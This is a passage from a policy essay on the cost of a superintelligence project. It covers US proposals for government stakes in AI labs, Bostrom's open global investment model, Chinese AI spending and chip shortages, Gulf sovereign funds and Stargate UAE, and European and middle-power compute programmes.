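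OpenAI then discussed giving the government 5% of the company, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that other leading AI companies do the same, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

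Bernie Sanders' Senate bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825), goes much further. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call (2026). The companies would pay in shares, which would go into a public fund. The president would choose seven commissioners from a bipartisan list, subject to Senate confirmation, to vote the fund's shares. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate the two.

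The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says that a 5% yearly dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The dividend would total $350 billion a year, more than five times the four hyperscalers' recent free cash flow. To pay it, the fund would have to sell shares, or the companies would have to cut their investment.

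Neither the bill nor OpenAI's offer would bring an AI company any new money, because the state would get the shares without paying for them. The bill is better understood as a way to gain control. With half the votes and seats on the boards, the commissioners could block a dangerous training run, and Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down. Critics quoted by The Center Square say the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge it in court. In June, Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and Sanders had no cosponsors. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

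Full nationalisation would give the state the most control, and some commentators now want it. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't own. But the US Constitution requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes. If half the stock of the companies in Sanders' bill is worth $7 trillion, all of it would cost $14 trillion, or about 43% of GDP. Buying a single lab worth $1 trillion would cost as much as nearly four years of spending on the scale of Apollo, and wouldn't buy any more chips. The state would also need the researchers to stay, but owning the labs wouldn't let it force them to.

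### Bostrom's alternative

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) argues that AGI development should stay in companies whose shares people, funds and governments worldwide can buy. The host government would regulate these companies and could stop them from releasing a dangerous product, but it would promise not to seize the companies. This is fairly close to how the industry already works, so it needs no new institution or huge public budget.

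One version has a single company, "AGI Corp". Anyone could buy ordinary shares with one vote each, while shares with ten or a thousand votes would go to founders or to citizens of countries that accepted common safety rules. No country could own more than perhaps 20%. Bostrom is undecided whether one company or several would be better. Competition limits each company's power, but a single leader could more easily pause for safety work.

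Part of the case is about fairness, because an American state project would leave out the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. Bostrom compares the two models using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had one, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and the comparison is a poor guide to control, because small shareholders rarely decide anything. But it weakens the claim that public ownership by one country is obviously more democratic for the rest of the world.

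The argument about power is stronger. In a national project, the people who command the army would also command the superintelligence, possibly in secret. Harry Truman didn't know about the Manhattan Project while he was vice-president. If a private company builds superintelligence and the government regulates it, each can resist the other. Aschenbrenner replies that courts, elections and military traditions have restrained the American government for centuries, while the governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". Both arguments have merit, but it is unclear how well the restraints on government would hold if AI could do the work of the officials and soldiers who might refuse an illegal order.

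Bostrom's model depends on a promise that the government has strong reasons to break. Bostrom admits that AI companies could be easier targets than weapons makers, because they may earn enormous profits while employing few people and putting others out of work. Proposed safeguards include data centres in several countries, and digital keys that would let foreign governments jointly shut down American sites if Washington seized the company. The Pentagon seems unlikely to accept such keys on machines it relied on. Ownership by voters and politicians might protect the company better, because a seizure would cost them money.

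S. 4825 is the kind of seizure that Bostrom wants to rule out. But Bostrom also thinks public funds should own some of the shares, so that people who can't afford to invest don't feel left out. If the government bought a modest stake at the market price, that would fit the model and give the company cash. Because regulators may be too slow for a fast-moving crisis, Bostrom would also accept government representatives inside the company, or even a public-private partnership. The model would then look a lot like the contractor arrangement that Aschenbrenner described.

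### What Congress might pay for

A year of spending on the scale of the Apollo program would be nearly five times the budget request of the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. The department requested $53.91 billion for fiscal 2027, according to its *Budget in Brief*. That request would cut funding for its Office of Science by 13%. Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, denies diverting research money to it, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

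Congress has been reluctant to approve much smaller sums. IFP reports that the administration asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, but the House signalled that it wouldn't include the money. IFP also points to pressure from the growing federal deficit. Gil has said that Genesis needs more money and a bipartisan law to outlast political changes, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Funding and a bipartisan law would matter far more for a superintelligence project, because cancelling it halfway could leave the government with half-built data centres and no model.

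Congress can approve trillions of dollars in an emergency, even if it resists spending $1.2 billion in a normal year. Aschenbrenner cites the spring of 2020, when it approved pandemic spending worth more than 10% of GDP within weeks. The same share today would be about $3.3 trillion, enough to pay for the $2.5 trillion of equipment the illustrative project would have to add in 2029. But most pandemic aid went directly to households and businesses, which could spend it at once. A government that waited for a frightening event before funding a data centre would then need about two years to build it, unless it took over one that a company had already built.

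## Could China pay for a rival project?

China could afford an Apollo-sized superintelligence project. Its GDP is roughly $21 trillion, about two-thirds of America's, and its largest technology companies already invest almost as much as such a project would cost. Data centres are cheaper to build there, and electricity is plentiful. The main obstacle is chips, because Chinese factories can't yet make enough good ones and the United States restricts sales of better ones. It is also unclear whether the Chinese government wants a superintelligence, since its published plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy.

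### What Chinese companies are spending

According to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*, the credit rating agency Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to invest about $140 billion in 2026, up from $65 billion in 2025. Moody's expects six American companies to invest more than $785 billion. In 2025, Goldman Sachs expected the top Chinese internet firms to invest a little over $70 billion in 2026, so their spending is growing much faster than forecast.

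Newer company results roughly support the Moody's estimate. The table shows each company's latest published spending as an annual rate, converted at 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Company | Latest capital expenditure | Yearly pace |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 118 billion yuan, April–September 2026 | $35 billion |
| Tencent | 134 billion yuan, April–September 2026 | $40 billion |
| Baidu | 11.4 billion yuan, April–June 2026 | $7 billion |
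| ByteDance | Reported plans only | $30–70 billion |
| Total | | $112–152 billion |

Alibaba's figure comes from 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Tencent's combines the second-quarter figure that Moody's used with the third-quarter one in 李 (2026), in *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？*

ByteDance, which created TikTok, is the biggest uncertainty because it is private and doesn't publish full accounts. It had planned to spend over 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*. By September it was discussing up to $70 billion for the year and perhaps $100 billion in 2027, according to 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* The Moody's total of $140 billion must already include much of ByteDance's spending, since the other three companies account for only $82 billion of it at their recent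 pace. Adding another $70 billion would count much of that spending twice.

Some of Tencent's spending could also be counted twice. 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) calculates that Tencent paid about 86 billion yuan in advance for computing in the third quarter, on top of its capital expenditure. Some of that money may appear again later, as Tencent's own equipment or in the accounts of its computing suppliers. Adding loans and subsidies to these totals would also cause double counting, because they help pay for spending that is already included.

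Higher prices explain part of the growth. The value of China's integrated circuit imports rose 58% in the first seven months of 2026, but their volume rose only about 8%, according to BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review by the Bank of Finland's research institute. The average price therefore rose by almost half, so Chinese companies are getting much less additional computing than their budgets suggest.

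### Can China afford it?

China could spend about $168 billion a year at the Apollo yardstick of 0.8% of GDP. Its leading technology companies already spend 0.7% of GDP, though that covers all their customers and services. The illustrative project would cost $150 billion in 2027, which China could afford. In 2028 it would cost $450 billion, or 2.1% of China's GDP. Four US companies plan to invest about the same share of American GDP in 2026, so the effort would be huge but conceivable.

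China also has a lot of wealth. Alibaba had 487.9 billion yuan ($72.8 billion) in cash and liquid investments at the end of September, according to Radiocor's *Alibaba*. It had used up 79.1 billion yuan in six months, and at that rate the rest would last about three years. Moody's thinks the large companies on both sides of the Pacific could keep up their high spending for one to two years without serious damage to their credit.

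The state is much richer. China's central bank holds more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves, which would pay for many years of an Apollo-sized programme. But the reserves also support the currency, and they are most useful for buying things abroad. The most important foreign purchase for a superintelligence project would be advanced chips, which China often can't get at any price.

The funds Beijing has set aside for AI and chips are far smaller. The third phase of its national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($51 billion) to invest over many years. A national AI fund set up in 2025 has about 60 billion yuan ($9 billion).

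Chinese labs are less able than American ones to borrow against future sales. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI. Z.ai lost $680 million in 2025 on revenue of $105 million (Gordon 2026, *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*). Venture capital is also scarcer in China. Investors valued Moonshot AI, one of the best-known Chinese startups, at $18 billion, less than the $30 billion Anthropic raised in a single round in February.

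The big companies can use profits from shopping, games and advertising, but these no longer cover all their spending. Alibaba's free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion yuan in the third quarter, and Tencent's was minus 69.1 billion, mostly because of its advance payments. ByteDance made a net profit of $20 billion in the first half of the year, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. A $70 billion budget would probably require savings or outside money as well.

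So far, Chinese tech companies have found it easy to raise outside money. Alibaba sold new shares worth HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) in August to invest in AI. ByteDance asked banks for a $20 billion loan, and they offered more than $30 billion. It settled on $29.6 billion for three years, at an interest rate only 0.68 percentage points above the benchmark for overnight dollar loans.

The Chinese state controls most of the country's largest banks, so if private lenders lost interest, it could have those banks lend to a lab with nothing to sell. A fall in the stock market would therefore be less likely to end a Chinese project than an American one. The banks would still bear the losses if the project failed, and the state would probably have to rescue them.

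### Cheaper buildings and spare power

A dollar buys more data centre in China than in the United States. Land, construction and cooling all cost less there, according to Moody's, and local governments offer cheap land, access to green energy, tax breaks and faster approvals. Some of this help never appears in a company's capital expenditure, which is one reason comparing budgets makes China look weaker than it is.

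ByteDance plans to add 5–6 GW of computing capacity in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, by early 2028. Soochow Securities, a Chinese broker, puts the upfront cost of an AI data centre at about 160 billion yuan ($24 billion) per gigawatt, according to 虎嗅网's *张一鸣2800亿重仓* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate is $38 billion per gigawatt.

Cheap land and labour probably don't explain the whole difference. Servers make up about 60% of the yearly cost of Epoch AI's model data centre, which works out at roughly $21 billion upfront. If a Chinese company paid the same for its servers, it would have only about $3 billion per gigawatt left for the building, cooling and networking. The Soochow estimate is probably based at least partly on cheaper, less powerful chips, in which case a Chinese gigawatt would provide less computing power than an American one.

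China has an advantage in electricity. Gordon reports that Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 GW of spare generating capacity by 2030, roughly three times what all the world's data centres are projected to need. This spare power makes it easier to use inefficient chips, because a Chinese data centre can run more of them to make up for some of their weakness.

Even so, the United States has far more data centre capacity. The International Energy Agency estimates that American capacity was 52 GW at the end of 2025 and Chinese capacity was 28 GW, and it expects them to reach 100 GW and 67 GW by 2030. The gap would grow from 24 GW to 33 GW, but China's capacity would rise from about half of the American total to two-thirds. These figures cover data centres of every kind, many of which contain few AI chips.

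### Chips are the limit

China makes AI chips, but their performance and yields (the share of chips that work) remain far behind those of the American supply chain, according to Gordon. Chinese factories can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so they have to make advanced chips with older equipment, which is slower and wastes more silicon.

Figures for Chinese AI chip output are scarce. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese AI chip company, planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. According to its specifications, each chip is about four-fifths as fast as an Nvidia H100, so 600,000 would equal about 480,000 H100s. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had several times that much computing power at the end of 2025. Huawei's output may differ from its plan, and other Chinese companies also make AI chips. Alibaba has announced a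 new one, the Zhenwu V900, for early 2027.

Chinese chips are already good enough for some frontier work. Meituan, a food delivery company, trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese processors, according to Fortune (2026). But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November that the company's next model might take longer to train because advanced chips had become harder to get, both in China and abroad. *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* (郑, 2026) reports that Lau also said Chinese chips could fully handle inference. China might therefore be able to run many copies of a superintelligence that it would struggle to train.

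Chinese companies have used foreign data centres to get round the shortage. ByteDance has a $25 billion project in Thailand and is building a $40 billion complex in Brazil, but it needs a licence to equip either with advanced American chips. The November rule has also led lenders to slow or pause work on four loans worth $7.8 billion to Asian data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026).

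Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are now moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent expects its spending to stay near its peak through 2027. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term targets for computing capacity and investment. So the new rules have given Alibaba a reason to spend less, even though it has the money.

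### What an Apollo-sized programme would buy

If China spent 0.8% of its GDP on data centres for a year, at the Soochow price, it could build

$21 trillion × 0.008 ≈ $168 billion ≈ 1.13 trillion yuan,

1.13 trillion ÷ 160 billion ≈ 7 GW.

By the same measure, an American programme would spend $261 billion and get 6.9 GW. China's lower costs would thus make up for its smaller economy, at least in terms of power. At American prices, China would get only 4.4 GW.

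If China could fill the 7 GW with H100s or chips of similar efficiency, it would have 4.9 million of them, at 700,000 per gigawatt. Running for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed, they would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly ten times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The latest Nvidia chips would do much more with the same power.

Chinese chips alone couldn't fill the programme's buildings. All of Huawei's planned 910C output for 2026 would provide about a tenth of the computing power of those 4.9 million H100s. Even if Chinese factories made three times as much and the programme took all of it, the programme would still lack more than two-thirds of its intended computing power, and other Chinese companies would get none of those chips.

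Chip factories would probably be the best use of the unspent money, but new ones take years to build. Buying chips on the grey market would help a little, though 4.9 million chips are far too many to smuggle unnoticed.

A small fraction of the intended computing could be enough to keep China close behind. A 100-day run on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s would reach about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is within the estimated range for Astra. That assumes the chips work together as well as Nvidia's, which is doubtful, and it leaves no computing for experiments. If the final run used a tenth of the research compute, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, the whole effort would take ten times as much computing as the run itself.

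Chinese labs have partly made up for the shortage with better engineering. Zhu Wenjia, who leads post-training for ByteDance's models, said that a training system the company built in 2023 reaches more than 55% of its chips' theoretical speed, according to 钛媒体's *字节公开AGI自研路线* (2026). Berg and Ho assumed 40%, so a cluster running at ByteDance's rate would do over a third more work than one running at theirs. BOFIT cites an Epoch AI comparison in which Chinese models trail the best American ones by about seven months.

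ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, is less optimistic about catching up. According to *张一鸣谈字节AI* (范, 2026), he told staff that the company could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not draw level until 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. His main concern was that ByteDance trains its models on too little data. Zhu said that frontier labs may use close to 200 trillion tokens (pieces of text) for pre-training, several times as many as Chinese companies use. ByteDance also says it won't distil other companies' models, which means giving up one of the cheapest ways to follow a leader.

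### Is Beijing trying to build superintelligence?

China's official plans mostly emphasise using AI. The State Council's "AI+" programme aims to bring it into manufacturing, healthcare, transport, communications and public administration. BOFIT reports that the five-year plan for 2026–2030 promotes "embodied" AI, meaning robots and drones. Local governments subsidise one-person companies that build AI agents. A government could want all of this without wanting a system that outperforms thousands of coordinated experts.

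Some Chinese companies openly aim for AGI or superintelligence. In September 2025, Wu presented a roadmap in which AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. He called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. ByteDance says it is pursuing AGI. According to Epoch AI, job postings at DeepSeek and Moonshot focus narrowly on improving language models or building products on top of them, while larger companies pursue a wider range of research.

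Alibaba's roadmap is weak evidence of what the Chinese state wants, and only slightly better evidence of what the company will pay for. Alibaba sells computing, so it benefits when customers believe they will need far more of it. Wu defended the company's spending to investors by arguing that AI computing should pay for itself within three years. That is a plan for a profitable cloud business, though it could also produce much of the equipment a superintelligence project would need.

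Analysts disagree about what China will do. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected China's leaders to recognize the importance of AGI and respond with an enormous effort, building power plants faster than the United States and stealing the research they lacked. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They want the United States to avoid provoking a race, which makes sense only if American actions could change China's aims.

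Public spending so far fits Rendall and colleagues' view better. At the Soochow price, the entire national AI fund would pay for less than 0.4 GW. A secret programme is possible, but one on the scale of Apollo would need several gigawatts and most of China's best chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would notice if those chips disappeared from the market.

But Aschenbrenner's forecast is about what China will do once its leaders take AGI seriously, so today's budgets can't refute it. If the leaders changed their minds, they wouldn't need to wait for new data centres. They could order the big technology companies to pool their existing chips, and tell the state banks to cover the companies' lost income.

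## Could other wealthy states pay for one, alone or together?

A few other wealthy states could pay for the early years of a superintelligence project. State investors in the United Arab Emirates hold enough to cover the illustrative project's compute bill through 2028, and the European Union's economy is about as large as China's. But none of these states is known to be running such a project. The Gulf monarchies buy small stakes in American labs and build data centres that depend on American chips. Most other middle powers have public AI programmes that would each buy only a fraction of a gigawatt of computing capacity. Together, the middle powers could buy far more if they agreed quickly and the United States kept selling them chips.

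### How quickly the Gulf could spend its money

About a dozen Gulf sovereign wealth funds together manage $4–6 trillion, according to estimates cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Even the lower figure is twice what the illustrative project would cost through 2029. But some of these funds could raise cash much faster than others.

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) would struggle to pay. It had $906 billion at the end of 2025, according to AGSI's *Evaluating the PIF’s Financial Performance and New Strategic Direction*. Most of its recent growth came from the government, which gave it 16% of the state oil company Aramco, worth about $320 billion. Those transfers have stopped, and the fund now borrows for more of its new investments. It lost an estimated 4.4% in 2025. Its American-listed shares, which would be among the easiest assets to sell, were worth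 $13 billion, about a third of the price of a gigawatt.

Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates, is in a better position. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority manages $1.1 trillion, according to MEED Mashreq Industry Insight's *Beyond oil*. Mubadala, another of the emirate's funds, had $385 billion at the end of 2025 (The National, 2026). Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI* puts the total for all Emirati state investors at $2.9 trillion. Most estimates put Qatar's fund at somewhat more than $500 billion.

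The main Gulf funds invested a record $119 billion in 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi PIF Tops List of Sovereign Funds Worldwide in 2025*. That total includes the $28.8 billion purchase of the video game company Electronic Arts. The illustrative project would cost $150 billion in 2027 alone, so a Gulf government paying for it would have to sell assets it already owns. For the Emirates, the $650 billion needed through 2028 would be 22% of its state investors' assets. By the end of 2029 the total would reach $2 trillion, or 69% of those assets, and the country would have put most of its savings into chips that lose their value within a few years.

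### What a stake in a lab buys

In practice, the Gulf funds have mostly bought shares. MGX, an investment firm Abu Dhabi launched in 2024, has raised about $50 billion for AI from the region's sovereign funds and from global investors, Semafor reports. It has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the Emirates' national security adviser.

Fifty billion dollars would now buy only a small share of a frontier lab. Anthropic's funding round in May 2026, in which MGX took part, valued the company at $965 billion (Hancock, 2026, *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*). If MGX had put its whole fund into Anthropic at that price, it would own about 5%.

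Humain, an AI company backed by the PIF, invested $3 billion in xAI in February and called itself a "significant" minority shareholder. xAI then merged with Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and Humain's stake became SpaceX shares. In June, SpaceX was preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Even if Humain's stake had tripled in value by then, it would have been only 0.5% of the company. Qatar's fund had also invested in xAI in 2024.

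Stakes this small don't give investors control over a lab. Anthropic's rules make control even harder to buy, because a trust with no financial stake can elect most of its board.

But the money may have bought goodwill in Washington. The rule that eased the Emirates' access to chips in July, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), mentions more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the country's help in the war with Iran. This fits the argument in *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy* (Roll, 2026) that Gulf states use their funds to gain influence abroad as well as to prepare for life after oil. For a small country, chip access is probably worth more than a seat on a lab's board, although the US government can take it away.

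### Stargate UAE and its chips

The Emirates is also building at home. In May 2025, it announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners. G42, an AI company that Sheikh Tahnoon controls, leads the project. In exchange for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

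The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is a joint project with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. G42's data centre company has finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and is starting to test them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The campus received its first Nvidia chips in May 2026 but isn't fully operating yet. Two hundred megawatts could run about 140,000 H100s, and OpenAI may have 25 to 30 times that capacity by the end of the year.

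Press reports disagree on whether $30 billion is the cost of the entire 5 GW campus (Hancock) or only its first gigawatt (The Straits Times). The first gigawatt is much more plausible, because 5 GW would cost $190 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt. The full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

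Under the July rule, Emirati government agencies can buy advanced AI chips without a licence. G42 and its cloud company, Core42, can too, but both must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their approval. G42 has considered selling shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). The exemption for government agencies doesn't cover state-owned companies, so MGX still needs licences, although the US government has said it intends to look on its applications favourably. Saudi Arabia and Qatar get nothing from this rule.

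The UAE also reaffirmed that it would match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). If the match is dollar for dollar, each gigawatt built in Abu Dhabi for $38 billion commits the country to spending the same amount in the United States.

A government has some power over any data centre on its soil. The Emirates could cut off the electricity at Stargate UAE or seize the machines. This gives it more leverage than a 1% shareholding does, but it could probably use that leverage only once, because the United States would then stop sending chips. Seizing the machines might not give it a usable model either, since a lab can encrypt its weights or keep its best model out of the country. And if G42 becomes American, the Emirates' leading AI company will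 also be subject to US law. These terms make sense for a country that wants plenty of AI and good relations with Washington, but they would be a poor basis for an independent superintelligence project.

### What the Iran war changed

Gulf states used to promote themselves to investors as a safe place to build. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began airstrikes on Iran, which fired missiles and drones in response at neighbours that host American forces. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region still hadn't fully recovered by September. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

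According to people who spoke to Reuters, the Emirates now plans to spread most of the 5 GW over several sites instead of one campus. It may put some buildings underground and the most sensitive data inside mountains. The new designs include missile interceptors and jamming equipment. The first gigawatt will probably stay where it is, with extra protection. G42 says the work is going as planned.

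Nobody has published the cost of these changes. They may matter more for training than for serving users, who can connect to any of several smaller data centres. Labs can train one model across separate sites, but training is easier with all the chips in one place.

The war hasn't stopped the funds from investing abroad. The five biggest-spending funds from Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar invested almost $26 billion from March to May, according to Fortune (2026). That is an annual rate of about $100 billion, not far below the record pace of 2025. But Semafor reports that Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz trapped much of the region's oil wealth. The funds can't keep investing at this pace indefinitely if they stop receiving oil money. Governments may also want some of the funds' money back to repair refineries and buy air defences.

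### What the other middle powers spend

The table shows how many gigawatts countries without huge savings could buy with 0.8% of GDP, the Apollo yardstick, at $38 billion per gigawatt. The GDP figures are rounded. Governments announced the programmes in 2024 and 2025.

| | GDP | 0.8% of GDP | Capacity it would buy | A public AI programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | $22 trillion | $176 billion | 4.6 GW | €20 billion for AI gigafactories |
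| Japan | $4.4 trillion | $35 billion | 0.9 GW | ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) for AI and chips by fiscal 2030 |
| India | $4.3 trillion | $34 billion | 0.9 GW | ₹104 billion ($1.2 billion) over five years |
| United Kingdom | $4.2 trillion | $34 billion | 0.9 GW | Up to £500 million ($670 million) |
| Canada | $2.4 trillion | $19 billion | 0.5 GW | C$2 billion ($1.4 billion) over five years |
| South Korea | $1.9 trillion | $15 billion | 0.4 GW | 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for 2026 |

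South Korea comes closest to the yardstick. Its AI budget for 2026 is almost 0.4% of GDP, the share the Manhattan Project took in its peak year, though much of the money goes to helping Korean industry use AI. Japan's programme is the largest in the table, but a lot of it supports chip factories.

The British figure is the budget of the Sovereign AI Unit, which is supposed to make the country less dependent on foreign AI. That budget would pay for about a sixtieth of a gigawatt. Under a technology agreement with the United States, American companies are investing £31 billion in British AI infrastructure, about sixty times the unit's budget, according to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). Foreign companies will therefore probably own most of the new computing power in Britain.

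The EU's AI gigafactories are planned data centres with at least 100,000 AI chips each, funded partly by governments and partly by private investors. Five of them would have about 500,000 chips. If those were H100s, they would need roughly 0.7 GW. The plan's budget of €20 billion (about $23 billion) would buy about 0.6 GW, so it is realistic. But the plan is small, since all five together would have about an eighth of the capacity that forecasters expect OpenAI to have at the end of 2026.

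Norway is the only European country with savings on the scale of the Gulf states'. Its sovereign wealth fund holds about $2 trillion, nearly all of it in shares and bonds that it could sell quickly. A third of the fund would pay for the illustrative project through 2028. But the fund exists to support future generations, and a fiscal guideline limits withdrawals to about 3% a year, or $60 billion, which already pays for a large part of the national budget. The fund also invests only abroad, where it owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including stakes in Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, so Norwegians will gain if these companies do well out of AI. If the government sold the shares to build its own lab, it would give up small stakes across the industry to own a single lab that started very late.

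### How prepared is Europe?

Negele and colleagues, writing for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, judge that Europe isn't ready for AGI. They look at whether governments understand frontier AI development, how strong Europe's AI industry is, and whether official plans match the size of the problem.

The United Kingdom is rated well ahead of the rest of Europe in its understanding of AI. Its AI Security Institute began with £100 million and has since been promised another £240 million. The EU's AI Office has wider legal powers and covers a much larger territory, but it started with €46 million and has no defence mandate. Germany has no equivalent institute.

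Europe's AI industry is weaker still. The EU hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing power, compared with 75% in the United States and 14% in China. Its start-ups attract 6% of global venture funding for AI. Models from the French company Mistral, Europe's leading developer, were 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese ones in 2025. Mistral had revenue of $30 million in 2024, while OpenAI's revenue was running at $10 billion a year by June 2025. A company that small can't borrow tens of billions of dollars against future sales the way the American labs do. Electricity also costs more in Europe than in the United States.

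The computing shares are rough because they come from lists of known AI clusters. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of data and counts 1.08 million H100 equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. These total about 1.4 million, less than a tenth of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were running worldwide at the end of 2025. Europe's true share could be noticeably higher or lower, but it would have to be several times higher to change the conclusion.

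Negele and colleagues recommend that the president of the European Commission order an "AGI Preparedness Report", modelled on former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which took about a year. They thought AGI would most plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly sooner. A year of study is reasonable on that timetable, but it is a long time if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027. Construction would take another two years, so a data centre recommended in such a report could hardly open before 2029 or 2030.

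### A joint project

Abecassis and colleagues propose that middle powers build frontier models together. The group of 29 includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and researchers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They call the possible members "AI bridge powers", meaning countries with researchers, data and computing power that can't keep up with the frontier alone. They leave membership open, and others could join later as research partners.

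Sharing makes economic sense because developing a model costs the same whether one country uses it or thirty, although the cost of serving users rises as a country uses more AI. The six economies in the table have a combined GDP of about $39 trillion, larger than that of the United States. Together, they could raise $313 billion a year through an Apollo-sized effort. In 2028 the illustrative project would cost $450 billion, or about 1.1% of their GDP, and perhaps half that if it had no paying customers to serve.

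Abecassis and colleagues project much smaller sums, with the most expensive training run costing $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading cluster $20.6 billion. They extend past growth of 2.4-fold a year for runs and 1.9-fold for clusters, a method they warn isn't very reliable, and they cite forecasts by others that are ten or more times higher. Their figures also cover one run and one cluster, not a year's work. If the final run takes a tenth of the research compute, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, a $6.6 billion run would imply about $66 billion a year for research, which is still only 0.17% of the six economies' GDP.

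The computing they want to pool is mostly European. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer already has 24,000 suitable chips, France is adding a machine called Alice Recoque, and the gigafactories would follow. If Jupiter's chips perform like H100s, a 100-day run at 40% of their theoretical speed would reach

24,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or about four times the total for GPT-4. On the same assumptions, all five gigafactories together would reach 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is within the estimated range for GPT-6 Astra. Newer chips could do several times more. So the planned machines could produce a model on the scale of OpenAI's largest in 2026, if they ran as one cluster and did nothing else for three months. But they won't be ready before 2027 at the earliest, and by then the frontier will have moved. Abecassis and colleagues accept this. They write that "significantly more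 investments are probably required" to keep up.

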